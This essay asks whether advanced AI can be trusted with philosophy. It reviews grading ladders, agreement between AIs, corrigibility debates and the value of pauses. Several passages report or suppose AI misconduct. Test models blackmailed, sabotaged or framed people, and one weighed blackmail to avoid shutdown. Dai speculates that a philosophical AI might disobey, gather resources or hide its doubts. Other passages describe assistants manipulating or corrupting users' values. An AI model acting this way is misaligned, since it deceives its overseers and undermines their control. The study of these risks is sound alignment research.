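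The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This is partly true, since many people who could never have written Parfit's books can tell that they are very good. But today's readers also know that able philosophers have spent decades trying to answer Parfit, and a new AI argument would have no such history. In chess, a beginner can tell that a grandmaster is stronger by watching who wins. Philosophy has no equivalent test, and this would matter most on the higher rungs, where graders would be judging arguments to which nobody had yet found the best objections.

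A small bias could also grow with each generation of AIs. Suppose the human graders slightly overrate elegant theories. The AIs they favour will tend to produce elegant theories and may well reward elegance in their own grading, so the next generation will favour it even more. After ten generations, the AIs might all defend elegant moral theories that are badly wrong, even as their scores kept improving. Dai doubts that human grading is safe at all once a far more capable AI is optimising for high grades. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the essay's author for Forethought's podcast, was also sceptical that AIs evaluating AIs would work as well as the plan needs.

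If graders ignore an AI's conclusion, they protect unpopular views but lose a useful check. An AI that concludes the Earth is flat must have made a mistake, and Bentham's Bulldog would let graders penalize such answers. But an AI might instead conclude that insect suffering matters more than all human suffering, which could be a moral discovery or an error comparable to believing the Earth is flat. Graders could teach the next generation to be conventional by penalizing that answer, or pass on a serious error by not penalizing it.

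Improving an AI's philosophical reasoning might also lead to several different conclusions, since a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog doubts this, arguing that anyone competent enough at biology can see that evolution is true and that ethics may be similar. But biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to help them agree.

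Less ambitious proposals are still useful. Human philosophers can probably train AIs to spot ambiguities and missing premises more reliably than most people do, and a government would be better off with such an adviser.

### Rules with a good record elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog credits arguably the most promising plan to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would first train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One AI might trust intuitions about particular cases, another might trust general principles, and a third might accept a looser fit with the data in return for a simpler theory. The developers would then see which AI does best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they can check the answers. Finally, they would ask the winner their philosophical questions, or combine the answers of several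 AIs that did well.

This assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on those that can't be checked. One reason to believe this, Carlsmith suggests, is that much of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear thinking in general, perhaps with some habits, such as a preference for simplicity, borrowed from subjects with clearer answers. People already reason similarly when they choose advisers. Someone whose forecasts are usually right deserves more of a hearing on other subjects than someone whose forecasts are usually wrong.

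But some rules make no difference until the AI turns to philosophy. Two AIs could reason identically about physics and elections even if one gave great weight to moral intuitions about particular cases and the other gave them almost none. They would get the same score on every checkable question, but the first would say it's wrong to create a mind that enjoys its own servitude and the second would disagree. The contest would give the developers no reason to believe either of them.

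Even if simplicity matters in both physics and ethics, it may not deserve the same weight in each. Physicists take simple theories seriously because many such theories have predicted well. Utilitarianism is simpler than ordinary morality, which includes promises, rights and special duties to one's own children, but there is no record of simple moral theories turning out to be true. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an AI may need the right intuitions to start with, but hopes that superintelligence will at least remove familiar biases, such as the tendency to neglect the difference in scale between a thousand deaths and a million.

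Shulman's plan looks most useful for questions that overlap with science, such as how to assign probabilities in strange situations, and for eliminating AIs that reason badly about everything. It assumes that several superintelligent AIs already exist, so it can't help anyone decide whether to build them.

### What agreement between AIs is worth

If several AIs trained in different ways reach the same answer, their agreement seems to be evidence that it is right. Bentham's Bulldog proposes adding this check to both the ladder and Shulman's plan, and trusting the AIs where they agree. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes.

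Suppose three AIs are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. They agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree they are right about 98% of the time (51.2 ÷ 52). If instead a single source of error affects all three in the same way, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so asking the second and third AI adds nothing.

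Real AIs would probably fall somewhere in between. Under the table's assumptions, a shared source decides all the AIs' answers on some fraction of the questions and is right 80% of the time. The AIs answer the remaining questions independently.

| Share of questions that the shared source decides | Chance that three agreeing AIs are right | Chance that ten agreeing AIs are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | over 99.9% |
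| 20% | 92% | 86% |
| 50% | 86% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the two middle rows, agreement among ten AIs is less trustworthy than agreement among three. Ten independent AIs would all agree only about 11% of the time, so when ten do agree, they are most likely all relying on the shared source. If a company consults more and more copies of similar models and they keep agreeing, it should trust their consensus less.

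The most obvious shared source of error is human writing. Three AIs trained separately on everything written around the ancient Mediterranean would probably have agreed that slavery was acceptable. On such questions, the AIs might do worse than chance. If each answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 40% of the time, three that agreed would be right only 23% of the time, even if their errors were otherwise independent. Giving the AIs different epistemic constitutions would make them less alike, but they would probably still have learned from many of the same books.

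Developers can measure how accurate their models are in mathematics and how often different models make the same mistake, but they can't measure either on the big questions of philosophy. Shared mistakes could easily be more common in ethics than in mathematics, because moral opinions vary with time and place in a way that arithmetic doesn't, so developers who assume the rates are equal may underestimate the problem.

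The reader who in 2019 suggested comparing models of philosophical reasoning only wanted the models to find one another's answers acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed. This would catch a blunder by one model but not one shared by all of them. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two AIs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, however much they have in common. A government could sensibly refuse to do anything irreversible while its AIs disagreed, without treating their agreement as permission to go ahead.

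### Philosophy as reflective humans would do it

Carlsmith instead wants AIs to do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not those ways are objectively correct. He is mainly interested in philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, two people with the same values might extend them differently when asked whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and perhaps no fact settles which of them is right. Each may still care a great deal that an AI extends those values their way. If so, making an AI good at ethics is less a matter of teaching it facts than of teaching it how a particular culture extends its values.

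The AI would need both the ability to reason like this and the disposition to do so. Carlsmith expects the disposition to be harder to achieve. A superintelligent AI could know what people would conclude about a moral dilemma without caring about their conclusion, just as a con artist may know what honesty requires without caring about being honest.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI knows that a patient will accept an operation if it mentions the survival rate and refuse if it mentions the death rate. It could ask which figure the patient wants to hear, but it can also predict how its wording of that question will affect the answer. Other situations may be too urgent or too complicated to explain to a human. The AI then has to decide for itself which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs got this systematically wrong, the result could be an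 existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith is much less demanding than Dai. He thinks people can build advanced AI without first settling the big philosophical questions, or even knowing how they would settle them, as long as they take the next few steps well. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and many philosophical mistakes do no lasting harm. They could therefore start by building AIs that avoid the obvious disasters, then use them to work on the finer points. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI must have perfect values before it is safe to switch on. But Carlsmith worries that people can't leave the problem of manipulation until the second stage, because the AIs helping with the research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

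Commenting on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai asked whose philosophy the AIs should learn. People disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on others, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophy, mistakes included, or find some compromise. Dai found none of these acceptable. Carlsmith treats this as a version of the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to. He's right about the similarity, but it doesn't make the choice easier. Even academic philosophers disagree about method. Another reader warned against building in reflective equilibrium, the common practice of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, because some philosophers reject it.

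Carlsmith suggests that developers collect good examples of people applying a concept to a new case in real life, which may teach models more than academic papers do. He also suggests letting models reflect at length in a contained setting to see how their views change, and developing tools that show how a model reached its conclusion.

### How far training in ethical reasoning carries over

Researchers at Anthropic have already tested something close to the disposition that Carlsmith wants. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments mainly on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiments used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Before extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

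They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, it fell to about 3%. In another set of examples, a user faces the dilemma, perhaps because they could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations cut misbehaviour to about zero, using roughly a twenty-eighth as much text as the direct method needed for a similar result. The model also did better on a broader audit, where direct training on the dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour.

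The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

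This is encouraging for Carlsmith's approach, since it suggests that models generalise better from reasons than from examples of good behaviour alone. But hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer, so the tests show whether a model will act on a moral answer that people already have. A model could pass all of them without being able to find a new one. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

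Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, later gave a less hopeful summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carried over and others did not. Philosophy is likely to be a hard case, because a conversation about a copyright dispute is much further from the question of how to share votes among a million copies of one mind than from a story about blackmail.

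Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to check how an AI reached a conclusion. In mathematics, people can still check the finished proof, but when nobody can verify a philosophical conclusion, people may have only the reasoning to check.

Carlsmith also hopes that AIs will help with the research, and on some research tasks they already do better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in models, including deception and flattery. The AIs' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues used public benchmarks to measure which methods worked, and they contrast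 this with tasks in which flawed human judgment could lead people to miss an AI's errors. Improving AI philosophy is probably one of those tasks.

### When a good philosopher stops obeying

Dai has argued that if one of these proposals works and an AI becomes a better philosopher than its makers, it may find reasons not to obey them. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain what they are. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should arguably follow them when they conflict with its makers' wishes. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, the AI's real values may differ from any human's. An AI that takes either possibility seriously can't be certain that it ought to serve people.

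Dai thinks a wise human with this much moral uncertainty would gather generally useful resources, try to avoid moral disasters, and wait until they understood morality better to decide how to use the resources. A wise AI might do the same for its own purposes. Its makers would struggle to tell this from an attempt to take power.

Developers could try to train such thoughts away, but this might make the AI worse at philosophy. The AI might come to believe that there are no moral truths, only because that belief is the easiest to combine with obedience. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them. Its advice would then be least reliable on what values an AI should have, which is one of the subjects where people especially need good advice.

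However, an AI that is good at philosophy might also find reasons to obey. A new surgeon who is sure the hospital's safety checklist is wrong should usually follow it anyway, because the hospital can't yet tell which new surgeons have good judgment. An AI's makers likewise can't tell a sound reason for disobedience from a persuasive but mistaken one, and a wise AI would take this into account. The argument is weaker when an order is plainly monstrous, but it applies to most ordinary disagreements.

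One model in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments reasoned along these lines. After training on the advice conversations, it considered blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down, and rejected it partly because an AI willing to do that ought to be shut down. But the model had learned from answers that Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution. In the experiments with direct training, the best example answers came from a model that the researchers had told to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. It's good that models can learn to reason like this, but Dai worries that training may decide the answer before a model does any philosophy. These experiments don't show that a philosopher without such training would reach the same conclusion.

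Developers might avoid much of the conflict by having one system do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, and another follow instructions without trying to do philosophy. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, make an even more modest proposal: tools that help human philosophers by finding relevant papers, translating arguments into formal logic, tracing how a position in one field bears on another, and simulating how a philosopher such as Philippa Foot might have replied. None of these tools would need to be a philosopher itself, but Clay and Ontiveros expect them to speed up philosophical progress considerably.

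This would leave the conclusions to people, so they would still be subject to the weaknesses of human judgment. A tool might show a parliament in an afternoon that its policy on digital minds contradicts its policy on animals, but the members would still have to decide which to change.

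## Postponing philosophical questions until after advanced AI

The fourth premise is that humanity cannot safely postpone hard philosophical questions until after advanced AI. The strongest alternative is to first build corrigible AI, which would leave philosophical decisions to its overseers. People would use it to cure diseases and prevent wars, avoid doing anything irreversible, and then work on consciousness and population ethics with much better help than they have today. If this plan works, unsolved metaphilosophy is no reason to slow AI down and may even be a reason to build it sooner.

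### Assistants that leave the deciding to people

In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher who had switched to working on AI safety defended this plan against Dai. The philosopher expects developers to aim for assistants rather than agents that impose their own philosophy on the world. If someone asked such an assistant a moral question, it would set out every possible view, the most serious objections to each, the replies, the objections to those replies, and so on. Human philosophers have worked out very little of this because even a small part takes a whole career. Later philosophers can't fully rely on that work, since people make mistakes and checking a philosophical argument takes about as long as producing one.

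The philosopher also doubts that people could do much without such help. Understanding even one of the big questions well requires reading and thinking hard about at least ten papers, and an answer would probably fill a book that few people would read. Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, hoping to settle the main questions of ethics, but convinced very few of his colleagues. If that's the best people can do unaided, there is some reason to wait for better tools.

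But the philosopher blames Parfit's failure largely on differences in basic intuitions that no argument could change, and a map wouldn't change them either. Proofs in population ethics show that every possible answer has at least one unpleasant implication. An assistant could list these implications perfectly, and two people who read the list could still make opposite choices. The map would be very valuable because it would keep them from choosing out of ignorance, but the choice would still depend on human judgment, which AI might have changed by then.

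### Value corruption

Rohin Shah defended an earlier version of the plan in 2019, in a draft newsletter opinion that he shared with Dai in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He was most optimistic that corrigible AI would "just work", meaning that researchers would solve alignment, enough of the people overseeing AI would care about getting philosophy right, and those people would eventually succeed. He accepted that the problem was real and that almost nobody was working on it, but he hadn't thought about it enough to be confident, and it seemed to him more a question about humans than about AI.

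Dai replied that caring overseers aren't enough, because AI might change what they care about. Corrigible AI lets people fix the mistakes they notice, but a person whose values have changed may not see a mistake. If ten years with a flattering assistant have convinced a minister that digital minds don't matter, she won't ask it to correct anything, and a perfectly corrigible AI will keep doing as she says. Dai had not seen a plausible solution to such corruption, whether deliberate or accidental, that didn't require solving something as hard as metaphilosophy.

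Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption of people's values, but he saw it as a problem of incentives. He thought policymakers could address it by finding out who gains from the corruption and changing their incentives. He asked what a technical solution would look like, and whether engineers would have to restrict the AI. Dai thought people could work on both policy and technical solutions. On the technical side, he suggested an AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or one that consults idealised humans and so can undo the damage afterwards.

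Shah is right that policy can help. Regulators already punish companies that lie about their products, which they can do because someone can test whether, say, a pill works. But an assistant could gradually make its users care less about digital minds without telling them anything false. To forbid that, a regulator would need to distinguish corruption from ordinary persuasion. Researchers could run a cruder check without a theory of that difference, by giving similar groups of people different assistants for a year and then comparing their values. If the groups' values diverge, something other than the merits of the questions is probably influencing at least one group. The check would miss any influence that all the assistants share.

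Shah was more confident about accidental corruption. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their values drifting, since many people already do. If they make this worry clear to a corrigible AI and are cautious enough, it will take care not to corrupt them. It might fail, but he didn't think that was likely.

### Who the AI obeys and what it may ask

Dai then asked who would need to be cautious. If companies compete for customers, they will sell AI that does what its users want, so the users will have to be cautious and care about philosophy too. A few companies could agree not to offer users dangerous choices, but smaller developers might steal or reinvent the technology and offer them anyway. If AI obeys the companies or their overseers instead, those people will hold enormous power, and power tends to corrupt people even without AI.

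Shah hoped that the overseers would keep most of the power and that, although users could hurt themselves, wider governance would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. He said he would be quite afraid of a democracy in which ordinary users directed powerful AI, even if nobody's values had changed, so he didn't think value corruption was the main issue there. He agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. This is probably the least comfortable part of the plan, because leaving philosophy for humanity to work out later relies on a small group of people staying wise and willing to share the decision until then.

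In a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI would have to ask its overseers about many things it was unsure of, and Dai pointed out that the questions themselves might corrupt even good overseers. For example, an assistant might ask a grieving man whether he would like it to remove his attachment to his dead wife. He may never have thought of the attachment as optional, and after a month of such questions he may see all his loyalties as optional, whatever he answers.

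Shah replied that a corrupting question would presumably also corrupt people who thought of it themselves, so the problem doesn't come from AI. People could also use AI to develop a theory of value corruption, and the AI could hold back risky questions until the theory was finished. This is a good answer if there's plenty of time. Without a theory, the AI would have to guess which questions are risky, but it could hold back every doubtful one. However, if a hospital needs a decision on Tuesday, an AI that holds back its question must either act on its own guess about what people value or miss the deadline, and a rival hospital may be less willing to wait.

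### Whether AI could help with metaphilosophy

Shah's strongest argument was that if understanding philosophical reasoning is the best protection against corruption, the overseers and their corrigible AI could work on that together. Any work on metaphilosophy that people can do now should be easier with such an AI's help.

Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much with it either, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. He also wanted a head start on designs that can undo corruption, because such designs probably couldn't reverse corruption that happened before people switched to them.

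Shah saw two ways to read the first claim. One is that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, which would be no reason for people to work on it today. The other is that AI will be unable to help because people didn't work on it beforehand, and Shah saw no argument for believing this. The objection is fair, but Dai later asked how anyone would know that an AI that seemed to be helping with philosophy wasn't leading them astray. Early work might help with this, because people who understood even part of what makes philosophical reasoning good could test the AI's reasoning and reject the worst of it, even if they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

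They also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Shah noted that technology has long advanced faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He thought the gap might even shrink. He argued that animals have some capacity for technology but none for philosophy, and humans are only just capable of philosophy, so it may have more room for improvement. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that experiments keep technological research on track and that philosophy has no equivalent to them. Shah accepted this for research that machine learning does directly, but thought the comparison less clear if AI has to work through human reasoning.

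Even if Shah is right, the corrigible plan is limited by how fast people can absorb change. If AI sped up technology and philosophy equally, by a factor of twenty, a century's worth of both would arrive in five years. Parliaments, courts and voters would not be twenty times faster at taking it in. That would matter less if AI made the decisions, but corrigible AI is meant to leave them to people.

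Shah removed the "just work" opinion from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for his optimism, though he remained optimistic. He suggested that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has corrupted people's values, but immediately added that people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would think the same thing. Dai had not shown that the plan must fail. He was fine with people working on corrigibility but objected to confidence that might discourage them from trying anything else.

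### A map too large to read

Dai replied to the 2025 version of the plan that the map of arguments might become too large to use. If every argument about a single question has three serious replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. At a page each, all ten rounds come to about 89,000 pages, which would take someone who reads a hundred pages a day nearly two and a half years. Two more rounds would bring this to almost 22 years.

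Ending a philosophical debate early is risky because the next reply can reverse its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that a companion program's complaints are no evidence that it feels pain, because it learned them from human writing. A critic replies that children learn to say "ouch" from their parents. A third person answers that children, unlike the program, have nervous systems like their parents'. Each reply changes whether the original argument looks sound, and nobody knows how many more replies there will be.

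People don't usually need the whole map. Judges decide long cases from summaries, and the proofs in population ethics compress decades of argument into a few pages. But whoever writes a summary has to judge which of the 59,049 replies belong on the first page. An AI could do this without acting on a philosophical view in the ordinary sense, and its choices might still determine what most readers conclude. Dai adds that AI may have poor judgment about which lines of argument to pursue.

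Reading all the literature might not settle a philosophical question, since philosophers who know the same literature already disagree. Dai expects many people to be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion, especially if they keep facing urgent questions about how to use new technology. If they did, AI that was meant to assist them would be deciding philosophical questions, even though nobody had checked that it was good at philosophy.

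### The long reflection

The plan looks much safer if nothing is urgent. This is the appeal of the long reflection, a period in which humanity would put off every irreversible choice. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), MacAskill suggested that it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before humanity spreads to the stars, so that it doesn't spread its errors as well.

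Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, made the idea part of a larger strategy in his book *The Precipice*. In a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord puts existential security first, meaning that humanity has reduced the risk of a permanent catastrophe to a low level and can keep it there. Only then would people take their time deciding which future they want. Shah hoped the corrigible plan could include such a period, with overseers choosing to wait and AI helping them do so.

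Postponing these questions works only if humanity survives, nobody seizes the government or the resources of space in the meantime, and people stay free to change their minds. A thousand years of reflection under a state that punishes heresy would be worth very little. The agreement to postpone also has to last. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a millennium. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk must be below about one in 9,500. Powerful AI might enforce an agreement that reliably, but humanity would then have given AI control of its police before deciding whether AI should have such authority.

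*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that it may not make sense to divide humanity's strategy into two sequential stages. That seems right, at least for AI. The measures that make humanity safe will determine who controls the most powerful systems and what values developers train into them, both of which the reflection was meant to decide. One reader of Ord's book saw a related puzzle. An aligned superintelligence could presumably help people finish the reflection quickly, but if people need to know their values before they can align it, most of the reflection has to come first.

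A reader of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* proposed that humanity never settle philosophical questions irreversibly. Different communities would follow different philosophies and change them over time, as many people do over their lives. This would sacrifice an enormous amount if one of the philosophies is right, but it would avoid the enormous risk of imposing a wrong one everywhere. It is also easier to begin than a thousand-year treaty, because societies already live somewhat like this. They would still need common rules about what no community may do, and setting those rules would raise some of the hardest questions again, such as whether to intervene if a community creates a billion minds that enjoy their servitude.

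### Decisions that may not wait

Postponement also depends on which decisions people can put off. Some could become permanent within a few decades, even if nobody meant to settle a philosophical question by making them.

| Decision | How it could happen by default | Why it would be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing of AI | Courts apply property law to AI, or voters grant rights to companions they love | Whole industries depend on ownership, or the new rights-holders can outvote everyone else |
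| Claims on space resources | One company or state launches self-copying probes | A probe that leaves ten years later at the same speed never catches up |
| Transfers of authority to AI | Hospitals, armies and ministries each delegate to whatever performs best | People lose the skills and the understanding they would need to take over again |
| Values of future AI | Each generation of AI helps to train the next | Later systems, and the people they advise, may see nothing to correct |

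A moratorium could delay the space probes, since launches are visible and expensive. The law on AI could include an expiry date, which would at least force legislators to reconsider the question. Transfers of authority are harder to postpone because they happen in thousands of small steps, most of them sensible. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then still have every legal power to overrule AI without knowing when to use it.

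### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about transfers of this kind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees broadly agree that people will safely give authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should do so rather than fight to keep control. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic.

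Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei also distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knows of.

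Mills attributes to some Anthropic employees the view that philosophical questions should be postponed until AI can answer them. That view holds only if the third premise is false. Its supporters point to self-driving cars, saying that people should mostly stop driving once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. That argument works because anyone can count crashes, but no such statistics could show that an AI is better than a parliament at deciding which minds deserve rights.

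Amodei's stated position is closer to Shah's plan. He would have AI do more and more of the work while people settle philosophical questions through democratic institutions. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei's version depends on keeping tasks separate from government, which is easy for a car and much harder for a system that distributes money or medical care. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. An AI doing this task would also be applying a theory of justice.

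Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. They argued that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI's position therefore also assumes corrigible AI, with a limit on its capability so that people can still follow what it does. Like the long reflection, this position would keep choices open for as long as people need, but it wouldn't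 stop technological progress while they think.

Other people in the industry don't expect to have a choice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects what he calls a "silent consensus" that AI will take control. He says people share it because it seems inevitable, not because they think it's good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who doesn't want AI to rule humanity but can't see any other outcome once superintelligence exists. If that consensus is right, postponing the questions means letting AI answer them, whatever the companies intend.

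Mowshowitz thinks most of the companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AI. He says even a more detailed proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which would use AI monitoring to keep people in control, needs a cap on the pace of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. Every alternative Mowshowitz knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

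He may judge OpenAI's proposal too harshly, since a working limit would at least let people decide later. But OpenAI would loosen the limit as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows and as people become more capable. An AI could pass every safety test and still be much better at persuading voters than at moral philosophy. If OpenAI and its rivals then raised the limit, voters might be satisfied with the AI's advice even when its moral reasoning was wrong.

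## How much philosophical progress a pause would buy

If people can't safely leave philosophical questions until after advanced AI, they could delay the AI instead. The fifth premise is that delay, or research on metaphilosophy, would make the answers noticeably better. MacAskill and Dai argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about how much the answers would improve with extra time. Both want AI to slow down, but MacAskill thinks a few extra months at the right moment could do a great deal of good, while Dai wants decades.

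### Six extra months or ten extra years

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urges effective altruists to work on AI welfare, concentration of power and other problems that would remain even if AI never seized control. Dai replied that reducing all these risks to an acceptable level probably requires a long pause. MacAskill questioned that goal and preferred to ask how much good each extra stretch of time can be expected to do.

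MacAskill thinks the value of making an intelligence explosion last longer grows at most logarithmically with its length, meaning that each doubling adds no more value than the one before. On this view, extending it from 6 months to 12 would be worth at least as much as extending it from 10 years to 20. The first extension takes only 6 extra months and the second takes 120, so each extra month would be worth, on average, at least twenty times as much in the first case. He also thinks the shorter delay would be far easier to achieve.

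When nobody knows how hard a problem is, a reasonable guess is that the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the time spent on it. Suppose a question about consciousness might take anywhere from one year to 1,024 years of work, and the answer is equally likely to come in each of the ten doublings in that range. The chance of success then rises by ten percentage points between year 1 and year 2, and by another ten between year 512 and year 1,024.

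MacAskill suspects that the real curve flattens even faster than a logarithm. He thinks research problems usually behave that way, and that progress has a limit because it must stop once a problem is completely solved. But a limit only implies that the curve must eventually fall behind a logarithm, which rises forever. The curve could still start slowly and become steep later.

He also thinks short delays would keep people from being taken by surprise. That's probably true, but such delays would mostly help people prepare. With six months' warning, a government could draft a law on digital minds, but it probably couldn't find out whether those minds are conscious.

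The amount of philosophical progress made during a pause depends largely on how much AI speeds up philosophy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. If philosophy sped up as much, six extra months would allow five years of philosophical progress at today's pace, but only six months' worth if AI sped up only the subjects in which it can check its answers.

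Some proposed delays are even shorter or milder. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that the United States commit to a one-month pause once AI passes an agreed threshold, and use the month to hold a global convention on governing the intelligence explosion. On the logarithmic view, adding one month to a six-month explosion is worth as much as adding twenty months to a ten-year one, because both make it a sixth longer. A month might be long enough to agree on some rules for space, but it is hardly long enough to make progress in moral philosophy.

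*The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. Ball says most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown would give philosophers more time than an unrestrained intelligence explosion would, but less time to think about each new technology than they have now.

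### When several problems need solving

Dai answered that his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave three reasons why longer pauses might gain value faster than MacAskill expects. One is that a near-best future may require people to solve several problems. He illustrated this by comparing the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power.

Dai didn't say what x measures, but suppose it is the length of a pause in years and f is the chance of solving one problem by the end of the pause. That chance starts at 50%, and each decade halves the remaining chance of failure. If there are four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is f to the fourth power.

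| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.77 |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the decade before. With four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first (27 percentage points against 25), and the gains then shrink to 19 points in the third decade and 11 in the fourth. With eight, the curve would be steepest after twenty years instead of ten. So a long pause can be well worth having even if every problem shows the diminishing returns that MacAskill expects.

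Toby Ord made a related point in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Completely solving either problem would raise it to 10%, but halving both risks would raise it to about 30%. This strengthens the case for a pause, because extra time can help work on every problem at once, whereas a research grant usually helps with only one.

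In Dai's example, the first six months of a pause add about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of solving all four problems. That is 1.8 points a year, compared with an average of 2.5 over the first decade. A six-month pause therefore adds slightly less per month than a ten-year one, but the example doesn't show that short pauses are useless.

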